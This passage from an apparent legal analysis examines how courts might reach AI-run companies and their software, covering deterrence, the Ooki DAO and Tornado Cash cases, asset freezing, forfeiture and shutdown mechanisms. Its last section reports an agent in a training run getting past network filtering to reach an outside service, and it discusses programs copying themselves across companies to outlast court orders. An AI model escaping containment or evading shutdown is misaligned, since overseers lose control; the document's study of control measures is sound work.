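**Developers.** If a defect in the underlying model caused the harm, its developer is probably the richest defendant available. Whether American product liability law covers software is still disputed, but a 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective software, including AI systems, without proof of carelessness. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The victim still has to show a defect, and a model that sensibly carried out P's harmful instructions may not have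 one.

**Operators.** Andon Labs runs Luna day to day, so it would be the obvious defendant if Luna hurt somebody. Company A operates its own program, so the only other possible defendants are the web host and the people A hires. They are liable for their own wrongdoing but ordinarily not for A's.

### Whether punishment can deter a program

LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities are hard to deter because there is no one to imprison and because such an entity seeks to survive, if at all, only to serve some other goal. LoPucki concludes that nobody can deter the entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them".

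That qualification is a large concession. Most corporate crime is a means to an ordinary goal such as profit, and a capable program with that goal has a reason to avoid losing its money. Bayern makes the related point that these entities can still be "regulated, sued, or dissolved by the state".

However, the threat works only up to the value of what the company owns. Suppose A has $40,000 and could save $5,000 by breaking a safety rule, with a 10 percent chance that the state catches it and takes everything, including the $5,000. The expected loss is $4,500, which is less than the saving, so A does better by breaking the rule. Raising the fine to $1 million changes nothing, because A can't lose money it doesn't have. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected loss to $9,000 and makes obeying the rule the better choice. Having much more capital at risk would also make obeying the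 better choice, which is an argument for minimum capital rules. Human owners with limited liability make similar calculations, but they may also have to consider the risk of prison.

If a company is as valuable to software as LoPucki argues, losing the company's legal standing must also be a real penalty. The penalty is weaker than it looks because a replacement LLC costs so little, but the new company would not automatically have A's bank account, the trust of A's customers or the right to collect debts owed to A.

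Threats do not work on every program. A simple one that always buys from the cheapest supplier will not respond to them unless somebody has coded the law into it. An entity built to carry out one attack may spend everything it has on that attack, even if threatened with the loss of its assets. Against these, a court has to rely on disabling the company, which works whatever the program's goals are. For example, a storage broker with an empty bank account cannot pay its host. But because the program can copy itself into other companies, an order that names only one company will often be too narrow, and the court will need to reach the program as well.

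## Reaching the software and its assets after an order

Dissolving company A would change its legal status but would not stop the program that runs it, which is a process on a rented server. The program would keep taking orders and spending money until the host stopped the server, the prepaid hosting ran out or a payment failed. Imani, the receiver, could take over because the bank and the web host obeyed the court. If another copy of the program is running with a host that nobody has told about the order, the business could carry on after the company is dissolved.

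No known court case has dealt with an AI program that kept running after its company ceased to exist. The closest evidence comes from two American cases about services on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and runs smart contracts.

### The judgment against Ooki DAO

From June 2019 an LLC called bZeroX ran a trading service on Ethereum, where customers could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, controlled the service through administrator keys, which could change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 they passed the keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use them. The LLC no longer ran the service, but the software went on offering the same trades and collecting fees.

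The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in September 2022, alleging that the founders had made the change to put the service beyond the reach of regulators. The CFTC could not find an address or an officer to receive the court papers, so the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service* let it deliver them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in the DAO's online forum. A post discussing the lawsuit soon appeared in the forum, which was good evidence that someone had received the papers.

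Four outside groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked the court to reconsider. Some argued that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument in the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). The CFTC could have sued the LLC over its use of the administrator keys, and Orrick saw no reason it couldn't sue the group that now had them.

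California law recognises an unincorporated association when two or more persons join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The token holders had chosen to hold voting tokens, and their common purpose was to govern the DAO. Orrick added that fairness required treating the DAO as a legal entity because the service was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible". When the CFTC mentioned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, Orrick ordered the agency to serve them too.

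Nobody appeared for the DAO, and the CFTC won by default on June 8, 2023. According to the CFTC (2023), the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and permanently banned it from trading and registration. The court also held that the DAO was a "person" under the federal commodities statute. In a separate order, the CFTC had already found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

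The judgment also required outside firms to help take down the DAO's website. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) quotes the clause, which covers anyone who provided web hosting or domain registration "in the United States" for the DAO's sites. Nobody contested the clause, so another court might need more persuading before it orders companies that have done nothing wrong to help.

Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations* explains that people reached the trading service through its website, so closing the site would turn away most customers. But no web host could remove the smart contracts, which were on Ethereum. Token holders could have suspended trading with the administrator keys, but they had not appeared in court. No known published account establishes whether all trading stopped.

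Orrick's reasoning would help a claimant against a DAO with human voters but would help little against P's program. While company A exists, a claimant can sue A and serve its registered agent. Once A no longer exists, the program is not a group of two or more persons, even if there are two copies of it. P, unlike Bean and Kistner, is no longer a member of any organization, but a claimant could still sue P for carelessness in releasing the program.

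### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit coins in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, so an observer can't easily match the two. Its developers put it on Ethereum in 2019. The following year, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they permanently gave up the power to change the smart contracts that ran the pools. At least twenty contracts became immutable, meaning nobody can alter them, remove them or stop anyone from using them.

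North Korean hackers used the mixer Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which prohibited dealings with the mixer's property, including its smart contracts. The Treasury relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

Six users sued and lost in the trial court, but the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for them in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) explained that property must be something that can be owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people. Nobody could stop anyone from using the immutable contracts, so they were not property and the Treasury could not block them.

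The Treasury replied that its own regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, whereas a user of the mixer deals only with code. He rejected the trial judge's comparison of the code to a vending machine, which can make an offer on its owner's behalf, because the owner can turn off a vending machine and nobody could turn off the mixer. He also found that the code was not a service, only a tool that people used to provide one.

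The sanctions had also failed to stop the contracts from running, and by the court's account even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The people most affected were those who obeyed the law, such as one plaintiff who had used the mixer to donate anonymously to Ukraine. Willett acknowledged the danger of uncontrollable technology that sanctions can't reach but left it to Congress to change the statute.

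The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and described the removal as discretionary. The trial court still declared the sanctions unlawful that April and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

*Van Loon* probably protects very little AI software. Ethereum's computers run an immutable contract whenever a user pays the fee, so the contract needs no host of its own. A large AI model needs far more computing power than a blockchain can supply, so it runs on machines that somebody owns and can unplug. Willett made much the same distinction among Tornado Cash's contracts, since the developers could still disconnect the ones they had kept the power to change.

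Immutable code is a bigger problem for recovering money. If a company's coins are in a smart contract that nobody can change, a court can forbid people to deal with the contract but can't make it transfer the coins to a receiver.

### Firms that can carry out an order

Most of what a program does depends on firms that a court can reach:

| Firm | What an order can stop | What it leaves untouched |
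|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments from the company's accounts there | Money held anywhere else |
| Crypto exchange | Withdrawals of coins that it keeps for the customer | Wallets whose keys it doesn't have |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own tokens, usually from any wallet | Bitcoin and other issuers' tokens |
| Cloud host | The program's servers | Copies on other hosts |
| Domain registrar | The web address | The servers behind it |
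| AI model provider | The customer's access to its models | Models that run on somebody else's computers |

Suppose a court cancels A's certificate for abuse in March 2031 and appoints Imani, who finds $32,000 in assets. A has $12,000 in a bank and $9,000 of bitcoin at an exchange. The program's own wallet contains another $5,000 of bitcoin and $6,000 in stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar each.

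The bank and the exchange can hand over $21,000 once they have the order. An exchange is in roughly the same position as a bank, because it keeps the keys and the customer has only an account. It usually has identity documents too, although for A these may identify only P or a hired employee.

The $6,000 in stablecoins is easier to reach than it looks, because the main issuers can freeze their tokens in any wallet. Some can also cancel the frozen tokens and issue replacements to the rightful owner. After the 2022 sanctions, the issuer Circle froze about $75,000 of its tokens at Tornado Cash addresses, even though nobody could change the mixer's pool contracts. A 2025 US statute, the GENIUS Act, requires licensed issuers to be technically able to obey lawful orders of this kind. It takes effect no later than January 2027.

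Bitcoin has no issuer, so recovering the last $5,000 depends on the key. If the host's copy of the server includes the key, Imani can move the coins. Otherwise they stay under the program's control, and a surviving copy could use them to pay for about ten months of servers at $6,000 a year. It couldn't grow much unless it found new customers.

Orders to hosts and registrars affect the company's business more than they affect its money. Losing its web address would cost a storage broker most of its new customers, but might barely affect a chain of vending machines. Stopping the servers is more effective, as long as Imani knows where all of them are. An American order has little direct effect on a host with no presence in the United States, so Imani might have to ask a foreign court to recognise it.

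Model providers get less attention, although many AI agents rely on one for every decision. Luna runs on Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could presumably stop it by closing the account it uses. A court would have to identify that account precisely, or the order could cut off unrelated businesses. Cutting off the model also would not move the money or the customers' files.

A badly drafted order could also freeze an unrelated business, because one server can host many customers' websites and exchanges often keep different customers' coins together. An order should therefore name particular accounts and let anyone it affects ask the court to change it quickly.

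### Freezing assets when nobody knows the defendant

An English freezing order forbids a defendant from moving or spending assets before trial, usually up to the value of the claim. The claimant doesn't always need to know who the defendant is. In *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2017), the High Court froze the assets of unidentified fraudsters who had used a company's email system to send false payment instructions. The order was useful mainly because the claimant could show it to banks. A bank that knows about a freezing order and helps somebody break it risks contempt.

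A related order protects particular assets that the claimant says it owns. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers locked a Canadian insurance company's computers, and its English insurer paid a ransom of $950,000 in bitcoin. Investigators traced 96 of the bitcoins to the exchange Bitfinex. The judge accepted that bitcoin is property, barred the unknown holders from moving the coins and ordered the exchange to give information about the account.

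Courts make these orders on the assumption that the unknown defendant is a person. If the wallet belongs to company A, the claimant can name A. Once A is dissolved, an order against "persons unknown" who control the wallet might describe nobody, because only the program controls it. The claimant could instead make the exchange or stablecoin issuer a defendant, as the English insurer did with Bitfinex. No court is known to have decided the point.

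A freezing order also only keeps the money where it is. The claimant still has to win at trial, and must normally promise to pay for any loss the order causes if the claim fails. It is difficult to prove where coins went once they have passed through many wallets. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a fraud victim obtained early orders but lost his claim against a Thai exchange at trial because he could not prove that his stablecoins had reached it.

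### Suing the money itself

American civil forfeiture suits ownerless money unusually well because the government brings the case against the property itself and doesn't need a person or company as defendant. Cases are therefore named after the property, as in *United States v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, a 2020 case about cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen. The government publishes a notice, and anyone who claims an interest in the property can come forward. A program can't make a claim, and if nobody else does, the government can win by default.

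Forfeiture works only if the government shows that the property is more likely than not connected to certain crimes. The government can't forfeit A's legitimate storage fees merely because software earned them. If the alleged crime is fraud, it also has to prove fraudulent intent, and the law may not recognise any in a program acting alone. The gap in criminal liability could therefore protect money as well as the company. Forfeiture would be easier if the coins came from a human's fraud and the program only received them. Innocent owners, such as customers whose deposits are mixed in with the proceeds, can ask for their share.

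A forfeiture judgment gives the government title to the coins but not the private key needed to spend them. In 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers. It could do so because it had obtained the wallet's private key, though it did not say how. If the key were locked inside sealed hardware, the government would own coins it could not spend, like the Crown with a dissolved company's wallet.

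### When the operator wants to stop the program

An operator can stop its own software much more easily than a court can, but the shutdown can still go wrong. On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first query got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

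In November OpenAI described a much faster system. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds from a decision to stop a research job to the end of the model's output. The company's overview of its safeguards, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on November 18. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system notices a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
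2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is restored. Company A's program, by contrast, keeps running unless somebody intervenes. A legislature could copy OpenAI's design by requiring banks to stop an AI-run company's payments unless a named human confirms every month that they should continue. If that person disappeared, the payments would then stop without a court order.

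OpenAI can do this because it runs the computers. Its power does not come from company law, and it would be the same if OpenAI were a partnership or a government department. The system covers only OpenAI's own research jobs, and the company told reporters that it has separate shutdown arrangements for the services it sells. Neither would stop a program that runs a different firm's model on another company's servers. (Delaware's draft bill asks for a power of this kind when it makes the applicant swear that it can terminate the agent.)

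Some American politicians want to put shutdown powers into law. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. A Senate bill would leave companies in control of the switch, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California's governor signed an order telling officials to work towards a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Stan also reports that experts have doubts, partly because large models run in data centres around the world that their developers may not fully control.

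That objection matters less for P's program, which needs only a couple of rented servers that its web host can turn off in seconds. But OpenAI monitors what its models are doing, whereas a web host ordinarily sees only a paying customer and has no reason to investigate until it receives an order.
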